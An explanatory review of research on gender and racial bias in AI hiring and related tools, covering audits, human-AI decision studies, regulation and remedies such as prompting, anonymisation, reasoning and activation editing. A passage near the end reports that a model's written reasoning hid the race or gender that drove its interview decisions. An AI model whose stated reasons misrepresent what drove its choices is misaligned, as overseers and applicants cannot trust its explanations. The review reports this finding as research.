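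The evidence on pain relief best fits the view that an audit's results depend as much on the design of the test as on the model. A single name or a copied pain score was enough to create or hide a result, and the models showed no consistent preference for either sex. The same view explains much of the triage study, in which unstable models produced most of the changes. It does not explain why DeepSeek and Gemini ranked women as less urgent, much as people have done in some hospitals. This is the medical equivalent of a model repeating patterns in the job market. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gender gap in triage, but their small test could easily have missed one like this.

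Gemma's care summaries also resemble the existing habit of playing down women's illnesses, though nobody has traced this resemblance to the model's training text. The summaries contain nothing openly sexist, which fits the view that safety training hides stereotypes, but Rickman did not compare the model with and without that training. The appointments study supports that view more directly, because the models endorsed equal treatment and then chose by stereotype. However, it concerns transgender patients and may not apply to women and men in general. Jia and colleagues confirm that stereotypes about gender roles among medical staff exist, but not that they guide decisions.

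Lending is the only one of these domains where the evidence leans towards a preference for women. Arcuschin and colleagues' result agrees with Rozado's loan scenarios and with the decision models that Havinga tested, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap in lending. All of these studies used invented applicants, and the study of trust found the opposite in some models. A large test on real applications with known repayments could therefore change the conclusion.

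## Whether the gaps appear in tools in use and in people's final decisions

The loan officers in Jung's experiment judged real applications, but most studies so far gave a model an invented applicant and treated its answer as the final decision. An employer may adjust a tool before using it, and a recruiter may overrule its advice, so a gap found by testing a model on its own could grow, shrink or disappear before it affects anyone. Evidence from tools in use is scarce, and nearly all of it concerns hiring.

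### Four million applications to real jobs

The most extensive evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Stanford University. The study covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used screening software from one company, pymetrics, which supplied the data but could not veto the results.

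Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and the software recommends those who score above 0.5, who make up 58% of applicants on average. Employers are likely to reject the rest without looking at them. The model uses only the game results, so any gender gap must come from differences in how women and men play.

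Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to decide when a hiring practice deserves investigation. It relies on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's recommendation rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

A position fails if the ratio of recommendation rates is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all positions and found no failures. The Stanford-led team got the same result from pooled data, in which the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But their main finding, which concerns race, came from testing each position separately, when 82 of 772 failed for Black applicants and 47 of 883 failed for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI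 Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, equal rates would have let through about 40,000 more applications from the two groups.

Pooling can hide such disparities because opposite gaps cancel out, as in the PNAS study, or because large gaps at a few positions disappear among many small ones. It can even hide a disparity that runs the same way at every position, if women and men apply for different jobs. Here is an invented example:

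| Position | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agent | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Financial analyst | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

Women do worse than men at both positions but better overall, because most of them applied for the job with the higher recommendation rate.

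#### What the data show about gender

The gaps for gender were much smaller. Overall, the software recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. Of roughly 970 positions with enough data, 17 failed for women and one failed for men. Women sent 4,825 applications to those 17 positions, about 0.6% of all their applications, and the software would have recommended 1,218 more of these applications at equal rates. The data therefore show no sign that large gaps favoring men in some positions and women in others cancel out in the overall rates.

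Smaller gaps could still be common. If the software recommended 50% of the men and 41% of the women for a job, the ratio would be 0.82 and the position would pass. More than half of the applicants did not report their gender, and the test can easily miss a gap where few women apply. If 1,000 men and 30 women applied and the software recommended half the men, equal treatment would mean recommending about 15 women, but the gap would be statistically clear only if it recommended nine or fewer. The test is therefore most likely to miss a penalty for women in the jobs where the PNAS study found one.

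The figure for all women also does not show the large differences among them. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions that failed for Black women, compared with 35% for Black men. These figures compare each group with the best-performing combination of race and gender, which makes failure more likely than comparing women with men. Even so, an auditor who checked only the overall gender ratio would have missed most of the disadvantage that Black women faced.

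The mild result for gender does not show how biased language models are, because the pymetrics software never used names or CVs. The company also tries to remove disparities from each model before an employer uses it. This may explain why so few positions failed for women, though it did not prevent the racial disparities.

The study gives some support to Carrasco Farré's worry about many employers using the same software. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict, although only about 20 people were in this situation. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

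### Recruiters and software at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied gender in recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first received a list of suggestions from a model that compares the text of the job advertisement with each CV. They can use the list or skip it. The study covers 58,765 vacancies and 1.35 million contacts with candidates.

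Kaya and Bogers measured fairness among candidates qualified for the job by dividing the selection rate of the protected group by that of the other group, so 1 means equality. The model's suggestions scored 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. Recruiters' own searches scored 0.813. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for more candidates.

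This is some of the best evidence that human review can correct a tool, but it has two weaknesses. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the suggestions, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Jobindex also hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters. They may have been fairer than the model partly because they lacked this information, which recruiters elsewhere usually have.

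### People who follow biased advice

Recruiters at Jobindex could search without the model. People with a short list and only a few minutes to choose may rely on advice much more. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the United States simulated AI recommendations that favoured one racial group. All the main candidates had men's names, so the experiment tested racial bias and did not directly test gender bias.

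Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. One candidate was clearly unsuitable. The other four were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Anyone who rejected the unsuitable candidate therefore had to favour one group by two to one. These are the results for well-paid, high-status jobs, with the middle column averaged over the three racial comparisons:

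| Advice | Share of recommendations for white candidates | Chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Extreme bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderately biased advice almost exactly, but resisted slightly when the bias was extreme. Even people who rated the advice as poor changed their choices when it strongly favoured non-white candidates. Neither hiring experience nor scores on an Implicit Association Test about race and status made a clear difference. Jung had also found that such scores did not identify the biased loan officers.

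Recruiters would probably follow a tool less closely than the participants in this experiment did. The participants were members of an online panel who faced no consequences for a bad choice, and the four main candidates were so similar that following the advice didn't mean passing over a better one. If one had been clearly better, more people might have ignored a recommendation against him. But a small bias in a tool also matters most when candidates are this similar.

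#### Suggested words

Software can influence a decision without recommending anyone. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked 672 people to evaluate two candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. An AI writing assistant suggested short phrases as they typed. The suggestions for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were randomly assigned to be neutral, stereotypically feminine (such as "supportive") or stereotypically masculine (such as "analytical").

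Participants who received masculine suggestions rated Jennifer as more competent, chose her as leader and offered her a higher salary. They were also less willing to work with her. Liu and colleagues see this as a possible backlash, in which people dislike a woman who seems competent but not as warm as they expect women to be.

The same mechanism could easily work against women. In the PNAS study, models tended to describe women as friendly and helpful, so an ordinary assistant might offer the feminine suggestions without being designed to. The masculine suggestions were also assigned at random, not prompted by anything distinctive in Jennifer's CV. They raised her rating without telling participants anything new about her. Even if this offsets a stereotype, it is a questionable way to make an evaluation more accurate.

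### When the software is fairer than the recruiter

If recruiters are biased and the software is not, their willingness to follow it should reduce the bias in their decisions. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested this with applicants for a real web developer job. The experiment ran from November 2021 to February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Commercial software scored the applicants' written answers to five interview questions. Women averaged 32 out of 100 and men 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

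The researchers then asked 507 people who worked in technology, most of whom had experience of hiring, to each rate four applicants from 0 to 100. When the evaluators knew the applicants' first names, women averaged 71.6 and men 74.5. The gap disappeared without the names, so it probably came from the evaluators knowing the applicants' gender, not from the women's qualifications. When evaluators received both the names and the software's scores, women averaged 1.1 points less than men, a difference that could be due to chance.

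The evidence that AI scores closed the gender gap is weaker than the usual summary suggests. Finding a clear gap in one group of evaluators and an unclear gap in another does not prove that the two gaps differ. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci compared the average gaps directly and found that a difference as large as the one they observed would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The result was clearer near the top of the ratings, where employers choose whom to interview, with a corresponding figure of 2% at the 90th percentile. Without the software's scores, evaluators who believed that men are better web developers rated women 5.6 points lower than men. With the scores, the difference was 0.6 points.

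*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer field experiment. The researchers advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received more than 3,000 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently assessed 1,019 interviews. The tool gave women higher scores than the recruiters did and gave men lower ones. The share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher than on the recruiters' shortlists.

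That could be a correction of the recruiters' bias or a preference for women like the one Rozado found in language models. The researchers have some evidence that it was a correction. They looked up applicants' careers a year later and found that the tool's scores predicted employment and seniority at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. Extra points for being a woman should have made the predictions worse, unless the employers who later hired these people also preferred women. But the tool could still have given women a few extra points and predicted better overall, if it was much better than the recruiters at judging skills.

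In another experiment, an AI conducted some of the interviews and people made the hiring decisions. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters evaluated every interview, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. That figure covers all applicants, so it does not show whether women's and men's chances became more equal. In a survey described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, applicants reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one, but this measures only what they perceived.

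### Does the reviewer correct the tool, or the tool the reviewer?

These experiments seem to support two opposite claims, that human review corrects a biased tool and that a tool improves on biased humans. A simple model makes room for both:

final gap = w × tool's gap + (1 − w) × reviewer's gap

The weight w is 0 if the reviewer ignores the tool and 1 if the reviewer copies it. If one is more biased than the other, the final decision is fairer than the one the more biased of the two would have made alone.

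The published figures allow a rough estimate of w. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, extreme advice raised the chance of favouring white candidates from 49% to 90%. Always copying the advice would have raised it to 100%, so the weight is (90 − 49) ÷ (100 − 49), or about 0.8. In the 2024 experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, the evaluators' average rating fell from 73.1 to 56.3 when they received the software's scores, which averaged 31.3. The weight there is (73.1 − 56.3) ÷ (73.1 − 31.3), or about 0.4.

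The second weight can also predict the gender gap. The software favoured women by 2 points and the evaluators favoured men by 2.9, so the final gap for women should be 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2.9, or about −0.9. The actual gap was −1.1. The margins of error are so wide that the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the evaluators averaged their own opinion with a score that had no bias against women, rather than becoming less prejudiced. A score biased against women would have pulled them the other way.

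The Danish results only partly fit this averaging model. The suggestions that recruiters had reviewed were fairer than the AI model's list and slightly less fair than the recruiters' own searches, as an average would be. But the lists from recruiters who used the suggestions and then kept searching were the fairest, which averaging can't explain. Perhaps the suggestions prompted recruiters to look for the kinds of people who were missing, or perhaps recruiters used them for vacancies where fairness was easier to achieve.

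For gender, the randomised experiments in technology hiring support the claim that a good tool can improve on biased people's decisions. The evidence that people adopt a tool's bias is strong, but it concerns race. There is little reason to expect a very different result for gender, since the participants seemed to follow the advice whichever group it favoured. A reviewer who sees only Laura Harris's score would also struggle to notice a small gender bias, as the raters in safety training do.

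### Who applies when software does the judging

A tool can change who gets hired before it scores anyone, because some people may not want software to judge them. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci examined this in the first stage of their 2024 study. They told 726 people who had expressed interest in the web developer job that either AI or a hiring team would evaluate their interview answers, then counted how many finished the application:

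| Evaluator | Women who finished | Men who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 52% | 60% |
| AI | 69% | 48% |

Women's share of finished applications was 22% with the hiring team and 29% with AI, though this difference in shares could be due to chance. In a separate survey of people in the industry, women expected more bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may be why more of them finished their applications with AI.

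*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) found the opposite for women. In an online experiment, participants wrote an application and decided whether to enter it in a competition for money under each of four evaluation arrangements: a human, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a human. Compared with a human alone, ChatGPT alone reduced applications by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Participants were still reluctant to apply when a human was involved alongside ChatGPT, and it made no difference whether the evaluators knew the applicants' gender.

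The reluctance came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Women in that group applied least often, although ChatGPT gave their applications the highest scores of any group. An employer who relied on ChatGPT could therefore lose some of the applicants ChatGPT would have rated highest.

The settings may explain why the two studies disagree. Women applying for a real job in a male-dominated industry have more reason to expect prejudice from a hiring team than people competing for prize money online, so AI may look like the safer choice to them. Each applicant in the earlier study also heard about only one evaluator, while Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants compared four, which probably made the differences more noticeable. Opinions of AI may also have changed since the earlier study, which took place before most people had used a chatbot.

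The format of the interview seems to matter more than who evaluates it. In the 2026 experiment by Avery, Ip and colleagues, asking applicants to record their answers alone reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded version. The same hiring process could therefore give women higher scores and also lead more of them to drop out, and an audit of the scores would miss the dropouts.

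### What auditors have to check

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, regulates automated hiring tools. According to *BiasLab* (2026), employers may not use such a tool for hiring or promotion without an independent, published bias audit that covers sex among other categories. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues suggests the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

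The audit method is another weakness. City guidance allows a software company to give the auditor combined data from many employers, and the official example appears to merge all the data before calculating the impact ratios. Such an audit cannot reliably detect gaps that differ by occupation, because opposite gaps can cancel out. The software in the invented example above would pass even though it disadvantaged women for both jobs.

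Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the ratio for each position, as federal guidelines already call for in an employer's own hiring. That would keep an average across positions from hiding a gap in one of them, but the gap could still be too small to cross the threshold. The gap of 4.8 percentage points against women in the PNAS study's hiring simulation would break the four-fifths rule only if fewer than 24% of the men passed the first round. If half of them passed, the ratio would be about 0.90, and even an audit of electricians alone would show no violation. Auditors should publish the size of each gap and its margin of error, whether or not it crosses the threshold.

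At the federal level, the four-fifths rule is used to enforce Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers disparate impact. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 2025 put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, and in 2026 Bommasani and colleagues considered its effect on employment policy still unclear. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still bring claims, but they may get less help from federal agencies.

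The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on both the makers of high-risk software, such as recruitment tools, and the employers that use it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. European discrimination law applies in the meantime.

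The Act will also require human oversight of these systems. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who made the final decisions removed only about a fifth of an extreme bias, so an employer who relies on oversight should test those decisions as well as the tool's scores.

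## Whether instructions, hidden gender or reasoning remove the bias

If people who review a tool's advice remove so little of its bias, an employer has to reduce the bias in the tool itself. The employer can instruct the model to be fair, hide applicants' gender, or have the model reason before it answers. Anyone who runs an open model can also change the numbers inside it. Each remedy is based on a different assumption about where the bias arises, so testing them also provides evidence about its source.

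### Telling the model to be fair

The November 2026 PNAS study, in which six models wrote and scored CVs, gives little support to the idea that models can treat women and men equally but need a reminder to do so. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, and Antipov reports that this happened regardless of occupation.

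The original gap was only about 2.7%, even in the most segregated occupations. In the invented scores used earlier, a female electrician scored 73 and a comparable man 75. An extra 20% would raise her score to about 88. A female nurse's score, which already had a two-point advantage, would rise from 77 to about 92.

The models can change their scores in response to an instruction about gender. The neutral request may have failed because it does not specify a change. To follow it, a model scoring Laura Harris's CV would need to know that the same CV would have earned two more points under Daniel's name, but it has no second score to compare. Carrasco Farré told SMC España that the request's failure is important because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions.

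Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) added a short instruction to follow American guidance on disparate impact and disparate treatment. The effects of race and gender changed only modestly, in many cases by no more than the margin of error.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo gave seven models 120 real CVs with different names or pronouns. The models rated each candidate, decided whether to hire and suggested pay. Some prompts also told the model to uphold "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. This addition did not reliably reduce the gaps, which mostly favoured women in hiring and men in pay. It may have given the models conflicting instructions, since "diversity" can suggest favouring women while "unbiased" rules that out. The models are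 old, because the paper is based on a 2024 thesis.

Their measure of bias makes the result harder to interpret. It is 1 minus a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 3,000 answers for each sex and hiring rates near 50%, gaps of ten points and five points would both score above 0.999, so a prompt that halved the gap could appear to have no effect.

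Instructions worked much better in the simplest tests by Karvonen and Marks. The researchers tried four: a brief legal reminder, an emphatic warning against discrimination in either direction, advice to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement of fairness principles. These were enough with short prompts, but gaps of up to 12 points in favour of women or Black applicants appeared once the prompts included company details or strict selection limits. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description of its culture, which they had suspected was the cause.

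The realistic tests all included an anti-bias instruction, so the gaps might have been even larger without one. Still, an employer cannot assume that an instruction that works on a short prompt will also work in the full system.

The direction of the bias also differs between studies. The CVs in this study came from information technology, where most workers are men, and the models favoured women. The models in the PNAS study marked women down in the most male-dominated occupations. An instruction to favour women would worsen the first bias and overcorrect the second, so an employer would have to measure the bias in its own system before choosing an instruction.

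### Hiding the applicant's gender

In Rozado's test of paired CVs, leaving out the gender field reduced the preference for women only slightly, and replacing the names with neutral labels removed the rest. But each CV in that test appeared under both a woman's and a man's name, so nothing else in the text could consistently favour one sex. Hiding names and gender fields may work less well in practice, because real women and men may describe themselves differently, and other people may describe them differently too.

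In the PNAS study, a classifier correctly guessed the intended gender of model-written CVs 81% of the time after the researchers had removed direct signs of gender. Human writing seems to reveal less. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American training programme in anaesthesiology. They hid the names and changed every male word to its female equivalent, so that "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". They then trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender from the edited letters.

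The best of the three classifiers was right 63% of the time. A program that always answered "man" would have done better, because 69% of the letters were for men, yet Alexander and colleagues call the result well above chance. On a fairer measure that gives both sexes equal weight, the classifier scored 57%, the average of 40% for women's letters and 74% for men's, compared with 50% for guessing. The letters still contained a gender signal, but it was much weaker than in the model-written CVs.

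Words such as "delightful", "humanitarian" and "children" helped the classifiers identify women, while "military", "combat" and "humble" pointed to men. Alexander and colleagues blanked out the most revealing nouns, verbs and adjectives and retrained the classifiers. The best classifier's average fell only from 57% to 56%, or not at all, depending on how they had chosen the words, so many weak cues evidently remained.

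Another classifier, based on Llama 2, seemed to lose the signal completely. Its accuracy rose to 69% but its average fell to 50%, as would be expected if it answered "man" almost every time. The blanks may have disrupted its training, since a much smaller model could still find some signal in the same kind of edited text.

Deleting such words can also remove useful information. A hospital learns little about an anaesthetist from "delightful", but "military" and "humanitarian" may refer to years of relevant work. Alexander and colleagues warn that removing every cue would hide applicants' strengths and important experiences, and the letters they edited were often ungrammatical. They had no data on who got a place, so they could not test whether the cues affected decisions.

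Facts on a CV can also reveal which group a candidate belongs to. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a university's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black universities. A women's college or a women's football team could similarly hint at gender.

Hiding a name helps even less when applicants use the chatbot themselves. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. The chatbots may not have inferred gender, since matching a user's style could produce the same pattern. Either way, a woman who asks for help with a cover letter could get a less polished draft even if she doesn't give her name.

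These results show that part of the bias is in the documents themselves, so a tool that only deletes names cannot remove it. Hiding gender also leaves in place rules such as the penalty for career breaks. An employer that never records gender cannot check its results for gender bias, so it should store gender separately, where the model cannot see it.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning could help if the bias comes from learned associations that conflict with the principles a model learned in safety training. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model a chance to apply those principles before it answers. Apsel and Jones tested this with the word association test, running each stereotype 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without. On this scale, 1 is complete stereotyping and 0 is an even split. These are the average scores, first without reasoning and then with it:

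| Model | Career and family | Science and humanities | Power and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.99 → 0.23 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.70 → −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

None of the changes for Gemini and Llama was statistically clear. Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model for Claude and Gemini, but compared two different models for OpenAI, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop there. Llama had no such switch, so they told it to think step by step, but the same prompt prohibited any additional text. Llama may never have reasoned, so only the Gemini result is good evidence that reasoning can fail to reduce the bias on this test.

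Claude's score of −0.25 means that, with reasoning, it tended to pair words such as "dominant" with women and "timid" with men. Reasoning had partly reversed the stereotype instead of making the pairings even.

Reasoning did not weaken associations in general, since it made no clear difference to any model's results on the test with non-social words such as "cause" and "restore". Apsel and Jones suggest that when models reason, they draw on the values about social groups that developers emphasise in training. If so, the stereotype would still be in the model, and reasoning would only keep it out of the answer.

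Even on this test, reasoning sometimes increased bias. The OpenAI models' association of old age with unpleasant words rose from 0.47 to 0.75 with reasoning. Apsel and Jones also cite mixed results from other studies. Shaikh and colleagues in 2023 and Xuyang Wu and colleagues in 2025 found that reasoning amplified bias on some direct measures. However, when Kaneko and colleagues asked models to count the feminine or masculine words in a list, step-by-step reasoning made the models less likely to count a stereotyped word as gendered.

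#### Reasoning in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested commercial models on interview decisions rather than word sorting, using real CVs and a prompt that included Meta's company details. When the models answered only yes or no, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared. The gaps disappeared when the models first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, but returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The researchers report similar trends for gender, usually with smaller gaps.

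Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo found that asking models for reasons did not reliably reduce gender bias either, but made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the prompt and on whether names or pronouns indicated gender. In the medical scheduling experiment, too, explanations reduced some biases and increased another. An employer that turns reasoning on should therefore check how many people the system selects and whom.

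A model's written reasoning can fail to reveal any remaining bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs for which its decision depended on the candidate's race or gender and found no mention of either in its reasoning.

In one published example, the same CV got an interview under the name Tamika Williams but not under Todd Baker. Both answers noted about 20 years of experience, a military background and a CV that needed better formatting. The answer for Williams called the military skills transferable, while the answer for Baker cited the same background as a reason for doubt. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared. The names suggest different races as well as different genders, so the example does not show which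 mattered.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy tries to stop the model from using gender at all. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier research suggested that a model often represents a concept as a direction, meaning a consistent pattern of increases and decreases across the list. If gender has such a direction, it should be possible to neutralise it without retraining the model. The method has four steps:

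1. Run the model on short, artificial cases about women and men. At each layer, average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its usual variation, so that a few volatile numbers do not dominate. Scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the gender direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
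4. While the model reads a real CV, move every activation v to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the gender direction. The researchers removed a racial direction in the same way.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and u were (0.6, 0.8). If the men's average lies at 3 along this direction and the women's at 1, the midpoint b is 2. Daniel Harris's activation, (2.2, 2.1), is at position 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 2.1 = 3, so the edit subtracts u once and gives (1.6, 1.3). Laura's, (1.0, 0.5), is at position 1, so the edit adds u once and also gives (1.6, 1.3). The next layer then receives the same input for both. Real names differ in other ways too, so the match would not be perfect.

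The researchers tested the edit on four open models. Before the edit, the largest average gap they reported was in Mistral Small, which chose Black candidates for interviews 11 percentage points more often than white ones when the prompt included details about Meta. Gender gaps followed the same pattern but were generally smaller. After the edit, race and gender gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5.

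This is good evidence that the models' decisions depended on a fairly simple internal representation of the applicant's gender or race. The edit also worked on real CVs, although the directions it used came from artificial cases. It reduced the racial gap when the only clue to race was a university. The researchers did not run an equivalent test for gender, such as one with feminine and masculine wording.

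To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They also recorded the share of applicants each model accepted in the realistic hiring test:

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
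| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Accuracy fell only slightly, except in Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but this cannot easily explain Gemma 3 12B's rise of 13.5 points. If the model had a racial gap and a gender gap of 12 points each, and the edit raised every group to the rate of the most favoured one, the average would rise by only 12 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would have to reset its selection threshold.

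Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who had less success with a related method. Removing racial information from two smaller models cut the bias by about half, but the effect carried over poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks's method needs replication, especially for jobs outside information technology and prompts with full job descriptions. It also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models such as ChatGPT do not have, so they would depend on the developer to make the edit.

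### Three goals that can conflict

Researchers also disagree about what a successful remedy should achieve. Karvonen and Marks aim for the same CV to get the same answer under any name. An audit under the four-fifths rule compares how often a system selects women and men, regardless of what is on their CVs. Studies of wording look for stereotyped descriptions, even if these don't change anyone's result.

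Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, all with the necessary skills. Forty of the women and ten of the men have taken a career break of more than a year. The software rejects everyone with a break, and it rejects ten other women because of their names. The women's CVs also contain stereotyped phrases such as "always happy to help", which have no effect on this software. The company could try three remedies:

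| Remedy | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Identical treatment | Equal outcomes | No stereotyped language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 | No | No | No |
| Rewrite the stereotyped phrases | 90 | 50 | No | No | Yes |
| Hide the names | 90 | 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Hide the names, then interview 30 of the women with breaks | 90 | 90 | No | Yes | No |

With names hidden, identical CVs get the same result, but women's interview rate is still two-thirds of men's, well below the four-fifths threshold. Interviewing 30 more women equalises the rates, but the company still rejects a man with the same career break, and he could reasonably complain that his sex was the reason.

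Supporters of identical treatment can argue that each applicant deserves to be judged on the evidence about them. This view appears in one of the instructions that Karvonen and Marks tested, with the warning that favouring a group "risks replacing one kind of bias with another". The argument for comparing outcomes is that a rule applied equally to everyone can still exclude many more women than men for no good reason. Equal selection rates are a less convincing goal when applicants differ in ways that matter for the job, just as identical triage would be wrong for patients with different risks.

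Alexander and colleagues doubt that a technical remedy can solve the problem. They argue that removing every sign of gender treats identity as something an employer can switch off, and may let organisations avoid changing their practices. They suggest using software to warn reviewers about gendered language in a letter, along with a more diverse group of reviewers and training in implicit bias. The warning would preserve information about the applicant, but reviewers would still see the gender cues.

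In the example, the disagreement depends largely on whether a career break matters for the job. If it does not, the company can hide the names and drop the rule. All 200 applicants then qualify, which satisfies both identical treatment and equal outcomes. If the company is concerned about expired safety certificates, it can check for those directly. The software would then stop rejecting people with valid certificates, though women might still fail the check more often. Neither hiding the names nor editing the model's representation of gender would reveal that the rule was the problem.
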